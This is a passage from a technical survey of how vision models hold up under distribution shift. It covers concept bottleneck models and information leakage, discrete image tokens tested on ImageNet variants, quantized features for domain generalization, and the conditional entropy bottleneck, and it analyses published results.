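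Joint training encourages this kind of leakage. Telling the two species apart reduces label loss by up to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per image, while the scores of 0.95 and 0.75 add an average of only 0.17 in concept loss. The concept weight $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 4 for the added concept loss to outweigh this reduction, and even then the model could use scores of 0.99 and 0.95, which add only 0.03. Sequential training removes the label loss that pushes the concept predictor to encode the habitat, but the label predictor can still use any trace of the habitat in the scores. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on exact zeros and ones, so it cannot learn what the values in between stand for.

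An incomplete concept set makes leakage more useful. If "long bill" were also a concept and only the marsh species had long bills, the habitat would add no information about the species. Without such a concept, leakage is the only way to reduce the label loss.

In this example, correcting the concept would make the model worse, because both species would get a score of 1 and the label predictor would classify every bird as the marsh species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed a similar effect on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of photographs of 50 species with 85 yes-or-no attributes. They kept only nine attributes, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". A small network that received the true values of all nine identified 76.4% of the animals. A jointly trained CBM identified 76.3% using its own imperfect concept predictions, but only 69.6% when the researchers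 corrected every concept, because the corrections erased the extra information in the scores.

Banerji and coauthors (2025) developed two measures of leakage, one for the unintended information that concepts carry about the label and one for what they carry about each other. Both measures strongly predict how a model responds to corrections.

### Concept embedding models

Some newer models deliberately give the label predictor more than the concept scores, so that they stay accurate when the concept set is incomplete. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$ that concept $i$ is present:

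$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^{+}(x)+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-}(x).$$

Each vector typically has 16 numbers, so it can encode much more than whether an animal has stripes. A correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. But both vectors depend on the image $x$, so the selected one still contains whatever else the network encoded in it about that image.

This is useful on normal images. On noisy images, however, the selected vector may be unlike any that the label predictor was trained on, even though the concept is now correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

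They tested it on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs and on AwA2, using the full concept sets and randomly reduced ones. All models used the same pretrained ResNet-18 backbone. To create the shift, they added "salt and pepper" noise to each test image, changing up to 10% of its color values to their minimum or maximum. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts until none were left.

Before any corrections, all the concept models did badly on noisy images. On AwA2 with all 85 concepts, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 16.0% for a plain CBM and from 91.1% to 20.2% for a CEM. The table shows percent accuracy after the researchers corrected every concept, with normal images before the slash and noisy images after it. IntCEM is a CEM trained with simulated corrections, and MixCEM is the researchers' own model.

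| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 98.0 / 98.0 | 79.6 / 79.6 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 69.6 / 69.6 |
| CEM | 98.8 / 96.1 | 92.1 / 44.6 | 98.9 / 44.8 | 96.7 / 35.5 |
| IntCEM | 99.9 / 99.7 | 96.1 / 78.0 | 99.6 / 64.7 | 96.8 / 42.1 |
| MixCEM | 99.8 / 99.9 | 96.6 / 90.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.5 / 83.7 |

The plain CBM's two results are always equal because its label predictor receives only the corrected concepts, which are the same with or without noise. The model itself is not robust, scoring 16.0% before correction. The 99.5% is not impressive in itself either, because all images of a species share their concept labels, as with the birds, so an expert who supplies all 85 has practically identified the species.

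On AwA2, the CEM classified only 44.8% of the noisy images correctly even though it received the same complete description of the animal, so its prediction must depend heavily on something other than the named concepts. Correcting every concept shows whether the bottleneck limits what the model uses. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because before correction the CEM was slightly more accurate than the plain CBM on both normal and noisy images.

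Leakage poisoning can occur even when the concept set is complete, as it did on AwA2 with 85 concepts. It doesn't always occur with a complete set, though, because the CEM recovered almost fully on birds with 112 concepts. In a two-dimensional map of the CEM's internal vectors for the birds, noisy and normal images still formed separate groups after full correction. Much of that difference evidently did not affect the predicted labels.

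Hybrid CBMs, which add unlabeled units beside the concepts, had the same problem when the concept set was small. On AwA2 with nine concepts, correcting all of them brought a hybrid CBM to 92.4% on normal images but only 28.6% on noisy ones. ProbCBM, which replaces each corrected concept with a fixed learned vector, scored 75.6% on both.

### Missing information and the response to corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues want a model to meet two requirements. Its accuracy should not depend on whether the training concepts are complete. And after an expert corrects a set of concepts $S$, it should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only their true values $c_S$ to predict from $P(y\mid c_S)$. The second requirement should hold even if the image is too noisy to use.

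These requirements conflict. If the concepts don't determine the label, the model needs information that bypasses them, even after a correction. But on a shifted image, the same bypass carries corrupted information into the prediction. With 22 bird concepts and no corrections, the CEM identified 74.4% of normal images and the plain CBM 56.5%. On noisy images with all concepts corrected, the CEM identified 44.6% and the plain CBM 79.6%.

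Here too, the plain CBM fell short of the second requirement, although a small network given the 22 true concepts scored 87.6%. Joint training had probably fitted the CBM's label predictor to concept scores that carried extra information, so it made poor use of exact values. Blocking the bypass is therefore not enough to ensure that a model uses corrections well.

MixCEM tries to keep the bypass open for normal images and close it for shifted ones. Each concept has two fixed vectors, $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$, which are the same for every image. The model adds a residual $r_i(x)$ computed from the image, scaled by how certain the concept prediction is:

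$$c_i^{\pm}(x)=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. It is 0 when the predicted probability is 0 or 1, and 1 when the probability is 0.5. About 92% of the residual gets through at a probability of 0.99, about 53% at 0.9, and 3% at 0.6. This scaling relies on the researchers' observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images.

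To support the formula, training adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels when the model uses only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, so the label predictor has to work without residuals. Training also drops residuals at random.

With nine AwA2 concepts, MixCEM was within one percentage point of the standard network on normal images. On noisy images, it scored 83.7% after full correction, more than twice the CEM's 35.5%. This also exceeds the 76.4% achievable from the nine true concepts alone, so the residuals must have carried some useful information even there.

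After correction, MixCEM also did better under other corruptions and a change of style. On test images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it beat CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points. In another test, models learned to predict whether eleven handwritten digits added up to more than a threshold, with the identities of five of the digits as concepts, and were then tested on photographed house numbers. MixCEM scored about 31 points higher than CEM, 7 higher than IntCEM and 3 higher than ProbCBM on a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The large gap to CEM means little, because the researchers had trouble getting CEMs to learn this task at all.

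Before correction, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. MixCEM correctly identified 17.3% of noisy bird images with 112 concepts, compared with 9.7% for CEM, but on AwA2 with 85 concepts it scored 17.8% and CEM scored 20.2%. MixCEM therefore helps with noisy images mostly when an expert is available to correct the concepts.

The entropy formula may not be the main reason for the improvement. Giving the loss on the fixed vectors a small weight made MixCEM respond worse to corrections on both normal and noisy images, while training without randomly dropping residuals made little difference. MixCEM responded well to corrections even without the ordinary concept loss, presumably because the loss on the fixed vectors also uses the true concepts. Training a model to predict well from corrected concepts may therefore matter more than detecting which images have shifted.

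The formula also has a weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose noise on a photograph of a horse looks like stripes, and MixCEM gives "stripes" a probability of 0.99. The formula then keeps nearly all of the corrupted residual. An expert who marks the concept as absent switches the model to the other vector, but that vector also has a residual from the same noisy image. MixCEM calibrates its probabilities after training, but it uses validation images without the shift, so the probabilities may be badly calibrated on shifted images.

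A broken correlation could cause this more easily than noise could, because a familiar background behind the wrong bird is unlikely to raise the model's uncertainty. This may partly explain why plain CBMs beat MixCEM on TravelingBirds before any corrections when the concept set was complete.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues name two other limits. If the shift makes a concept unrecognizable to the expert, the expert cannot correct it, and the leaked information may still do harm. With incomplete concepts, corrections did not fully restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on normal images.

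### Whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image

A model without a bypass can still use the background if its concept predictor does. For example, a CBM that passes on only zeros and ones might predict "webbed feet" from the presence of water. Correcting the concept would repair the prediction, so the model would pass the test of full correction even though it relied on the water before the correction.

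*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested for this directly. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines the concept. For "red fruit", this would be the pixels that show the fruit. A predictor respects locality if changing the rest of the image does not change its score for the concept.

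Their simplest test covers part of the image with a constant value. Let $g_j(x)$ be the predicted score for concept $j$, and $M(x,k)$ the image with the region of concept $k$ covered. The test compares

$$\big|g_j(M(x,j))-g_j(x)\big|\quad\text{with}\quad\big|g_j(M(x,k))-g_j(x)\big|,$$

where the regions of $j$ and $k$ do not overlap, and averages over concepts. A predictor that uses the right region should have a large value on the left and a value near zero on the right. If covering an empty bowl lowers the score for "apple", the predictor was using the bowl.

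Another test searches for the change outside the local region that alters the score most. This finds any dependence on irrelevant pixels, but it is very strict because neural networks are generally sensitive to changes designed to mislead them. The search can also produce images that would never occur in practice.

Another test avoids such images by comparing real examples that have the same true value for a concept and measuring the largest difference in the predicted score. However, these examples can also differ inside the local region. A large score difference might mean only that the apple is harder to see in one of them, so this test partly measures ordinary concept errors.

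Raman and colleagues found that many concept models failed to respect locality, even on data without a planted shortcut. They attributed this to concept predictors that cannot always distinguish between concepts. If apples and bowls often appear together, a predictor can score well on "apple" by detecting either.

A high score for "red fruit" therefore doesn't establish that the model detected red fruit. The score could mislead anyone who reads the concepts as an explanation, and it can change under shift when the bowl disappears. Bénard and colleagues similarly found that even bird concepts scored by a vision-language model varied with the landscape. A locality test could reveal this dependence before a shift occurs, whereas correcting concepts reveals information that bypasses them, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

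### Adapting a bottleneck to unlabeled shifted data

Correcting concepts by hand takes an expert for every image. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, instead adjusted the model automatically, using shifted images without labels. They worked with foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, and left these unchanged. If $\phi(x)$ is the foundation model's representation of an image, the concept model built on top of it predicts

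$$f(x)=W C\,\phi(x)+b,$$

where each row of $C$ is the direction of one concept and $W$ contains the weights from concepts to labels. The prediction can use only the part of $\phi(x)$ that lies along the concept directions.

Choi and colleagues describe three ways in which such a model can fail:

- **The concept predictor is not robust.** Noise or blur leaves the concepts in the image unchanged, but their scores change anyway.
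- **The label predictor is not robust.** The concept scores correctly reflect a new background, but the weights still connect water with waterbirds.
- **The concept set is incomplete.** The concepts lack the information needed to predict correctly on both the old and the new data, whatever the weights.

The method, CONDA, has one step for each failure. For each shifted image, it first takes the label from the more confident of two predictors that do not use the bottleneck. These are a linear probe trained on $\phi(x)$ and a zero-shot classifier, which matches images to class names without training on the task.

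CONDA then adjusts $C$ so that each image's concept scores move closer to the training scores of its guessed class and away from those of other classes. This requires the stored averages and covariances of the training scores, but not the training images. Next, it refits $W$ and $b$ to the guessed labels. Finally, it adds new concept directions with their own weights, encouraging them to differ from the existing ones.

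The table shows average accuracy per class on shifted data, in percent. "Learned concepts" are unnamed directions selected during training for their accuracy. The CIFAR images have artificial corruptions, and Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from different hospitals.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Zero-shot | Post-hoc CBM, before and after CONDA | Learned concepts, before and after CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
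| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 84.1 | 66.7 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 55.3 | 51.9 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 54.1 | 61.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| MetaShift | 80.4 | 94.7 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.7 | 84.6 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

Before adaptation, comparing the post-hoc CBM with the linear probe shows the bottleneck's effect fairly well, because both use the same frozen representation. On Waterbirds, both models scored over 97% on the training distribution, but under shift the probe fell to 54.1% and the post-hoc CBM to 32.0%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The concept set contained no bird concepts, so the bottleneck left the model with little besides the background. The post-hoc CBM was 4 points ahead of the probe on MetaShift and 1.5 to 4 points behind on the other three datasets.

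CONDA improved average accuracy on all five datasets for both the post-hoc CBM and a CBM whose concepts came from the language model GPT-3. But it lowered the average accuracy of the CBM with learned concepts on three of them. On those three, the unadapted model was more accurate than both of the predictors used to estimate the labels, so CONDA was fitting it to labels that were less accurate than its own predictions.

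The gains may also come more from these predictors than from the bottleneck. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, where CONDA helped most, every adapted model scored within two points of the zero-shot classifier, so a model that only imitated that classifier would improve by about as much.

The three steps helped with different shifts. Adjusting the concept directions mattered most for corruptions and for Camelyon17, where the hospitals' lighting differs. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, most of the gain came from refitting the label weights and adding concepts. Using only the most relevant step sometimes worked better than using all three, which supports treating the failures as separate. But choosing the right step in practice would require knowing the kind of shift.

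Before CONDA adapted the post-hoc CBM to the shifted Waterbirds images, concepts such as land scenery had weights only towards "landbird". Afterwards, some of them had weights towards "waterbird", because the shifted images showed waterbirds on land. Choi and colleagues present this as a successful adjustment to the new data, but the model had partly replaced one spurious correlation with another and could fail again if the backgrounds changed back. The five directions that CONDA added are more promising, because an automatic labeling method matched three of them to feathers, wings and beaks, stable features missing from the original concept set.

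These additions also weaken the bottleneck. They contribute a separate term to the prediction that does not change when an expert corrects the original concepts, much like the unlabeled units of a hybrid CBM. Because CONDA fits the new directions to the shifted data, they may cause less trouble there than a bypass trained only on normal images. At the next shift, however, they could cause leakage poisoning, which correcting the original concepts would not remove.

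## Discrete image tokens on ImageNet shift benchmarks

Discrete codes have no names, so an expert cannot correct them as they would a concept. Researchers instead test codes under shift by feeding them to a network in place of its usual input and comparing its accuracy on altered images. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of classifier on codes, on pixels and on both, then tested all three on seven variants of ImageNet.

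### The seven variants

Three of the variants contain restyled images. ImageNet-Rendition has artworks and cartoons of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of all 1,000. Stylized-ImageNet keeps an object's shape but changes its texture. The correct label depends on the shape, so a cat with the skin of an elephant is still labeled a cat.

ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five strengths. Its score is the mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of an older reference network. Lower scores are better, and bad ones can exceed 100.

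The other variants are ordinary photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes. ObjectNet varies the background, context and viewpoint, so it mixes broken correlations with new combinations. ImageNet-A collects unedited photographs on which classifiers fail badly for any reason. Its objects are often much smaller than those in ImageNet. None of the seven variants adds new classes, so they do not test OOD detection.

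### Codes in place of pixels

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. It adds a second vector for the patch's position, then combines information across patches over many layers. Mao and colleagues replaced the pixel vector with one of 1,024 entries in a codebook. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then becomes 196 codes, one per patch, and each code takes 10 bits instead of the 6,144 bits needed for the patch's raw pixels.

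The codes came from a VQGAN, a version of the VQ-VAE with extra losses that make its reconstructions look realistic. It learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs without using their labels. Its encoder then stayed fixed while the transformer learned to classify, but the vector for each code could still change. The combined model represented each patch with 256 numbers from its code and 32 from its pixels.

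The table shows the results for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. All figures are percent accuracy except those in the last row.

| Test set | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73 | 78.67 | 79.48 |
| Rendition | 38.15 | 48.82 | 44.77 |
| Sketch | 28.60 | 39.10 | 34.59 |
| Stylized | 10.39 | 22.19 | 19.38 |
| ObjectNet | 28.71 | 30.27 | 30.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.34 | 66.52 | 68.05 |
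| ImageNet-A | 16.92 | 14.77 | 17.20 |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 53.51 | 55.21 | 46.22 |

With codes only, the model gained 10 to 12 points on each of the three restyled sets. It was no better than the pixel model on ordinary ImageNet, so these gains do not come from a generally stronger classifier. It also lost about two points on ImageNet-A, and its corruption error rose. A smaller transformer, ViT-S, also improved on Stylized, from 10.39% to 18.44%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 10.39% to 7.52% and its corruption error rose from 61.99 to 66.82.

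With more training data, the codes-only model fell much further behind the pixel model on ImageNet-A. When Mao and colleagues pretrained ViT-B on ImageNet-21K, which is about 11 times the size of ImageNet, the pixel model reached 46.59% on ImageNet-A and the codes-only model reached 36.64%. On Sketch, codes still raised accuracy from 37.83% to 44.72%.

The effect on corruptions is less consistent. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, codes lowered the corruption error from 49.62 to 45.86, but only when the codebook was also trained on ImageNet-21K. With a codebook trained on ordinary ImageNet, the error was 55.31. Codes from a plain VQ-VAE gave an error of 52.20 in the original setting, slightly better than pixels. For a ViT-B trained with weaker data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), codes cut the error from 88.72 to 74.82. Codes may therefore provide some of the resistance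 to noise that strong augmentation already provides.

The comparison is fairly well controlled. All models in the main table used the same training images and augmentation. The codes-only ViT-B trained for 800 passes through the data instead of 300. The researchers say this added 0.1 to 1 point, while longer training made the other models worse. The encoder also adds about 24 million parameters to the transformer's 86 million, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gains. A hybrid model with 111 million parameters, which first processes the image with a ResNet-50, scored only 7.50% on Stylized and 25.33% on Sketch.

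### Adding pixels back

The combined model recovered the loss on ImageNet-A and kept between 57% and 76% of the gains on the restyled sets. Its corruption error of 46.22 was much better than with either codes or pixels alone. Mao and colleagues varied how many numbers per patch came from the pixels:

| Numbers from pixels | Stylized | Sketch | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
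| 0 | 22.19 | 39.10 | 14.77 | 55.21 |
| 8 | 21.17 | 34.67 | 15.15 | 48.42 |
| 32 | 19.38 | 34.59 | 17.20 | 46.22 |
| 128 | 15.47 | 31.65 | 17.80 | 49.58 |
| Pixels only | 10.39 | 28.60 | 16.92 | 53.51 |

As the share of pixels grows, accuracy on Stylized ImageNet falls steadily, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rises as long as the codes are kept. Just eight numbers per patch cut the corruption error by nearly seven points. The researchers chose 32 numbers per patch after seeing results on these same test sets, but 16 and 64 gave similar scores, so the choice matters little.

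The pixels bypass the bottleneck, much like the image-dependent vectors in a concept embedding model. In that model, the bypass did harm on noisy images after an expert had corrected every concept. Here it helped, probably because nobody corrects the codes. Noise can change both codes and pixels, so they give the transformer separate, imperfect information about the same patch. The combined model's advantage was largest for changes to fine detail. Its error fell from 73.4 to 57.4 for glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, but only from 35.2 to 34.1 for fog.

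After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, adding pixels brought accuracy on ImageNet-A back to 44.97%, still slightly below the pixel model. Raising the image resolution from 384 to 512 pixels lifted it to 52.64%. This gain is consistent with codes losing small objects, since an object covers more patches at a higher resolution. However, the pixel model might have improved just as much at 512 pixels, and no result was reported for it at that resolution.

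### Shape, texture and position

Mao and colleagues argue that codes make the transformer rely more on shape. Their first piece of evidence is a set of 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The score counts only images that the model assigns to one of these two classes:

$$\text{shape score}=\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape}+\text{answers that match the texture}}.$$

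ResNet-50 scored 0.20, the pixel ViT-B 0.42 and the combined model 0.62. Humans in an earlier study had scored 0.96.

A ratio like this can rise even if a model gets no better at recognizing shapes. For example, a model that gives 21 answers by shape and 29 by texture scores 0.42. If its texture answers fall to 13, it scores 0.62 with the same 21 shapes recognized. *FlexiViT* (2022) reports this effect in vision transformers with larger patches, which had higher shape scores mainly because they recognized fewer textures. In Mao and colleagues' combined model, recognition by shape did improve, since accuracy also rose from 10.39% to 19.38% on Stylized, where only the shape counts as correct.

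Burgert and colleagues also point out that the misleading texture covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. They add that the human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. The human score of 0.96 may therefore be too high a target. These problems matter less for the difference between the networks' scores of 0.42 and 0.62, because both networks saw the same images.

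Codes could also raise the shape score by withholding texture from the transformer, without teaching it to prefer shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that adding noise to the input raised the shape score of vision-language models to as much as 89.5%, but somewhat reduced accuracy. The noise destroyed the texture without changing the models. A network with a low score may still have information about shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), simple classifiers could recover shape from the features of networks that mostly classified images by texture.

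To check whether the convolutional encoder was responsible for the gain, Mao and colleagues joined the pixels to continuous features from an encoder with the same architecture. This control had a shape score of about 0.3, lower than the pixel model's. Its best results across six feature vector sizes were 10.47% on Stylized and 25.50% on Sketch, so it produced essentially none of the gain. This is good evidence that a convolutional encoder alone does not help, but weaker evidence that rounding does, because the researchers don't specify whether the continuous encoder was also trained by reconstruction and then kept fixed. A stricter control would use the same encoder and skip only the rounding.

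The researchers also retrained the models without the vectors that mark each patch's position. The pixel model lost 2.8% of its ImageNet accuracy, falling from 78.73% to 76.51%. The combined model lost 29.2%, and the codes-only model lost 79.2%, falling from 78.67% to 16.34%. The hybrid with a ResNet-50 lost no accuracy, so convolution does not explain why the models with codes lost more than the pixel model.

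A single pixel patch can apparently contain enough detail to suggest a class, but a 10-bit code usually cannot, so the transformer has to combine many codes, and their positions matter. The codes-only model therefore relies heavily on spatial arrangement, which includes more than the outline of the object. For example, a network could also recognize a meadow because blue lies above green.

### What quantization removes

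The codebook has only 1,024 entries, so many slightly different patches must share a code, and their differences are lost. In Mao and colleagues' example reconstructions, the decoder kept the overall shape of a cat but generated a new texture for its eye. Text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects often came out wrong. In one photograph the codes lost the logo on a wheel, which could push a network to recognize the tire itself. In another they lost the small whales that gave the image its label.

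*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) uses such reconstructions to train classifiers and reports similar losses. Coarser quantizers blurred the spots on a peacock's tail, and the quantizer from the image generator DALL-E gave the lowest accuracy on ordinary images.

This explains both halves of the results. A sketch has no natural texture and a stylized image has a misleading one, so a model trained without fine texture is less likely to rely on cues that are missing or wrong. On ImageNet-A, a few small details may be the only evidence of what the object is. Other work has found a similar trade-off in networks that don't use discrete codes. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with higher shape scores are usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise. *Can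 Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that the shape score does not explain results on ImageNet-C, and that networks with higher scores are less accurate on ordinary ImageNet.

Quantization removes fine detail whether or not it is spurious. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks for everyday photographs do. If crop or forest texture is a stable feature, coarse codes could discard information the task needs.

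Coarse spurious features, however, such as the lake behind a waterbird, should survive discretization. The results on ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints change, are consistent with this. Codes raised accuracy there by only 1.6 points after training on ImageNet and lowered it by 0.4 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. So the gains on restyled images don't give us a reason to expect codes to help on Waterbirds.

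Near a boundary between two codebook entries, a tiny change is enough to switch the code, although Mao and colleagues also suggest that codes are invariant to small perturbations. *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) measured the share of an image's codes that stay the same under added noise. The share fell with stronger noise for every tokenizer (a network that turns images into codes), but faster for some than for others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers built on codes are highly vulnerable to changes designed to mislead the network.

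"Quantization" can also mean storing a network's numbers with fewer bits, which involves no codebook. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) found in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* that this kind of quantization can make vision-language models more robust to noise but increases their reliance on spurious correlations.

### Codebook size

If removing detail causes the gains, a smaller codebook should help more on Stylized and hurt more where detail matters. Mao and colleagues tested three sizes with a smaller encoder, using codes only:

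| Codebook entries | ImageNet | Stylized | Sketch | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.63 | 21.95 | 35.02 | 10.68 | 58.64 |
| 4,096 | 77.31 | 21.33 | 35.71 | 11.37 | 57.26 |
| 8,192 | 77.04 | 20.94 | 35.72 | 11.00 | 57.89 |

The researchers conclude that Stylized benefits most from strong quantization and that 4,096 entries give the best balance overall, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for either conclusion. All the Stylized accuracies are multiples of 1/1,280, so they apparently come from the same 1,280 images as the shape score. In that case, the model with the smallest codebook classified only 13 more images correctly than the model with the largest. The range of codebook sizes is also narrow, since going from 1,024 to 8,192 entries adds only 3 bits of information per patch.

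The encoder made a bigger difference. With 1,024 entries, the full-sized encoder scored 39.10% on Sketch and 14.77% on ImageNet-A, about four points more than the small encoder on each. A better encoder can evidently improve accuracy on both kinds of image with the same number of bits.

Codebook size can matter more when the classifier is simple. In *Tokenize Image as a Set*, a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet reached 44.8% accuracy with 1,024 codes and 61.0% with 8,192. A linear probe cannot combine codes the way a transformer can, so it may depend more on the information in each individual code.

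### Quantized features in domain generalization

In *Domain Generalization via Discrete Codebook Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) quantized the final feature map of a ResNet-18 with 256 codes, which put the codebook just before the classifier instead of at the input. They used labels to train the whole network together with the codebook, whereas Mao and colleagues kept their encoder fixed. The training data covered several kinds of images, and the test used a kind the network had not seen.

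They justify the method with a theorem about the distance between two distributions. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of continuous features in two kinds of images, and $P_d$ and $Q_d$ are the distributions after rounding each feature to the center of its interval, then

$$W(P,Q)\ge W(P_d,Q_d),$$

where $W$ is their measure of distance. For example, suppose that photographs and sketches of horses produce features in different halves of the same interval. Rounding merges the two halves and the difference disappears. But it would disappear just as surely if one half contained horses and the other giraffes. A single code for every image would reduce the distance to zero and make classification impossible. The theorem therefore explains how codes can hide a shift but does not show that they keep the features needed for the label.

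The experiments use PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. The table shows the percent accuracy of the method and of FACT, the method it extends, on whichever kind of image was left out of training.

| Unseen kind of image | FACT | With codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 78.57 | 82.62 |
| Cartoon | 75.30 | 78.71 |
| Art painting | 84.08 | 82.75 |
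| Photograph | 94.31 | 93.83 |

Accuracy again rose on sketches and cartoons, which have little natural texture, and fell slightly on paintings and photographs. In the paper's ablation on PACS, average accuracy was 81.71% without the two losses that train the codebook and 84.48% with both. This suggests that the codebook contributed to the gains, not only the surrounding training method.

The codebook also improved accuracy on some photographs from new places. On TerraIncognita, the collection of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, average accuracy rose from 43.87% to 46.63%. Accuracy rose at three of the four locations and fell by about one point at the other. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the average rose from 77.00% to 78.36%. Texture removal alone may not explain these gains, since animals at a new camera keep their natural texture. Codes at the end of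 a network can also merge differences in lighting or background that earlier layers have not removed.

Long and colleagues found codes that recurred across styles, including one for the ears and foreheads of dogs. These examples make the codes easier to interpret, but the researchers did not change individual codes to test whether the predictions depended on them.

### Why good reconstruction does not settle the question

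Much recent work on quantizers measures how well they reconstruct images. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) address codebook collapse, in which the encoder uses only a few of the available codes. They add a loss that matches the distribution of codebook entries to that of the encoder's outputs.

To test generalization, they trained quantizers on ImageNet and used them to reconstruct images from FFHQ, a portrait dataset. An ordinary quantizer used 1.7% of its 16,384 codes on the portraits, while theirs used 99.2%. Their quantizer also reduced reconstruction error by about a quarter and raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, from 27.18 to 28.62. They take this as evidence that their quantizer generalizes to unfamiliar data, and the results support that claim for reconstruction.

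Training a quantizer to reconstruct images rewards it for keeping the background as well as the object. Fang and colleagues' experiment has no labels or classifier, so it cannot measure how much a classifier relies on any feature.

Better reconstruction could even weaken the effect that helped on sketches. How evenly the quantizers used their codes on the portraits implies that a code carried about 8.4 bits on average in the ordinary quantizer and 13.8 bits in the improved one, so the improved quantizer is a looser bottleneck. Mao and colleagues' gains on Stylized and Sketch came with a loss of detail, and shrank when they added pixels back. A quantizer that preserves more texture might therefore do worse on sketches and better on ImageNet-A, although the small effect of codebook size in their tests makes this uncertain.

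Even on ordinary images, reconstruction quality poorly predicts how useful the codes are for recognition. *MergeTok* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared tokenizers on reconstruction error and linear probe accuracy. Hita had a reconstruction error of 1.03 and a probe accuracy of 36.6%. TiTok-L-32, which describes an image with only 32 codes, had a worse error of 2.21 but a probe accuracy of 60.0%. UniTok did well on both, with an error of 0.41 and an accuracy of 70.8%. These tokenizers also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not show that worse reconstruction causes better recognition.

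*PrimiTok* (2026) reports 70.5% zero-shot recognition accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.9% for a matched version of UniTok. It treats the encoder without quantization as the upper limit on performance because quantization loses information. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary images, but Mao and colleagues' codes gave higher accuracy than pixels on sketches even though they contained less information. To test whether a better quantizer changes which features a classifier uses, researchers would need to train the same classifier on each quantizer's codes and compare the results on restyled images, small objects and data with a planted shortcut.

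## Information bottleneck training on corrupted and unusual images

Discrete codes discard information by rounding, while an information bottleneck (IB) does so more gradually, with noise and a penalty. The main tests of this idea on shifted versions of ImageNet used the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which Fischer introduced in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020). Fischer hypothesized that networks fail on unusual inputs partly because they retain too much information about their training data. An ideal representation would keep exactly the information that bears on the label, so that $I(X;Y)=I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z)$. Fischer expected such a representation to give little weight to fragile features, but offered this only as an intuition to test.

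### How CEB works

The ordinary IB penalizes all the information the representation carries about the input, including the information about the label that the other term of the objective rewards. CEB penalizes only $I(Z;X\mid Y)$, the information the representation carries about the input beyond what the label provides. The two objectives are equivalent with suitable weights. They differ in practice because the variational IB pulls the representation of every image towards one fixed distribution, while CEB uses a separate distribution for each class.

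Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, made this a small change to a standard classifier. The network computes features $f(x)$, training adds standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to them, and a linear layer $q$ predicts the label from the sum. Each class $y$ has a learned mean $\mu_y$. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one image is

$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[-\log q(y\mid f(x)+\epsilon)\big]+\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\lVert f(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2 .$$

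A smaller $\rho$ means stronger compression. The penalty at $\rho=0$ is about 150 times as strong as at $\rho=5$. At test time the network runs without the noise.

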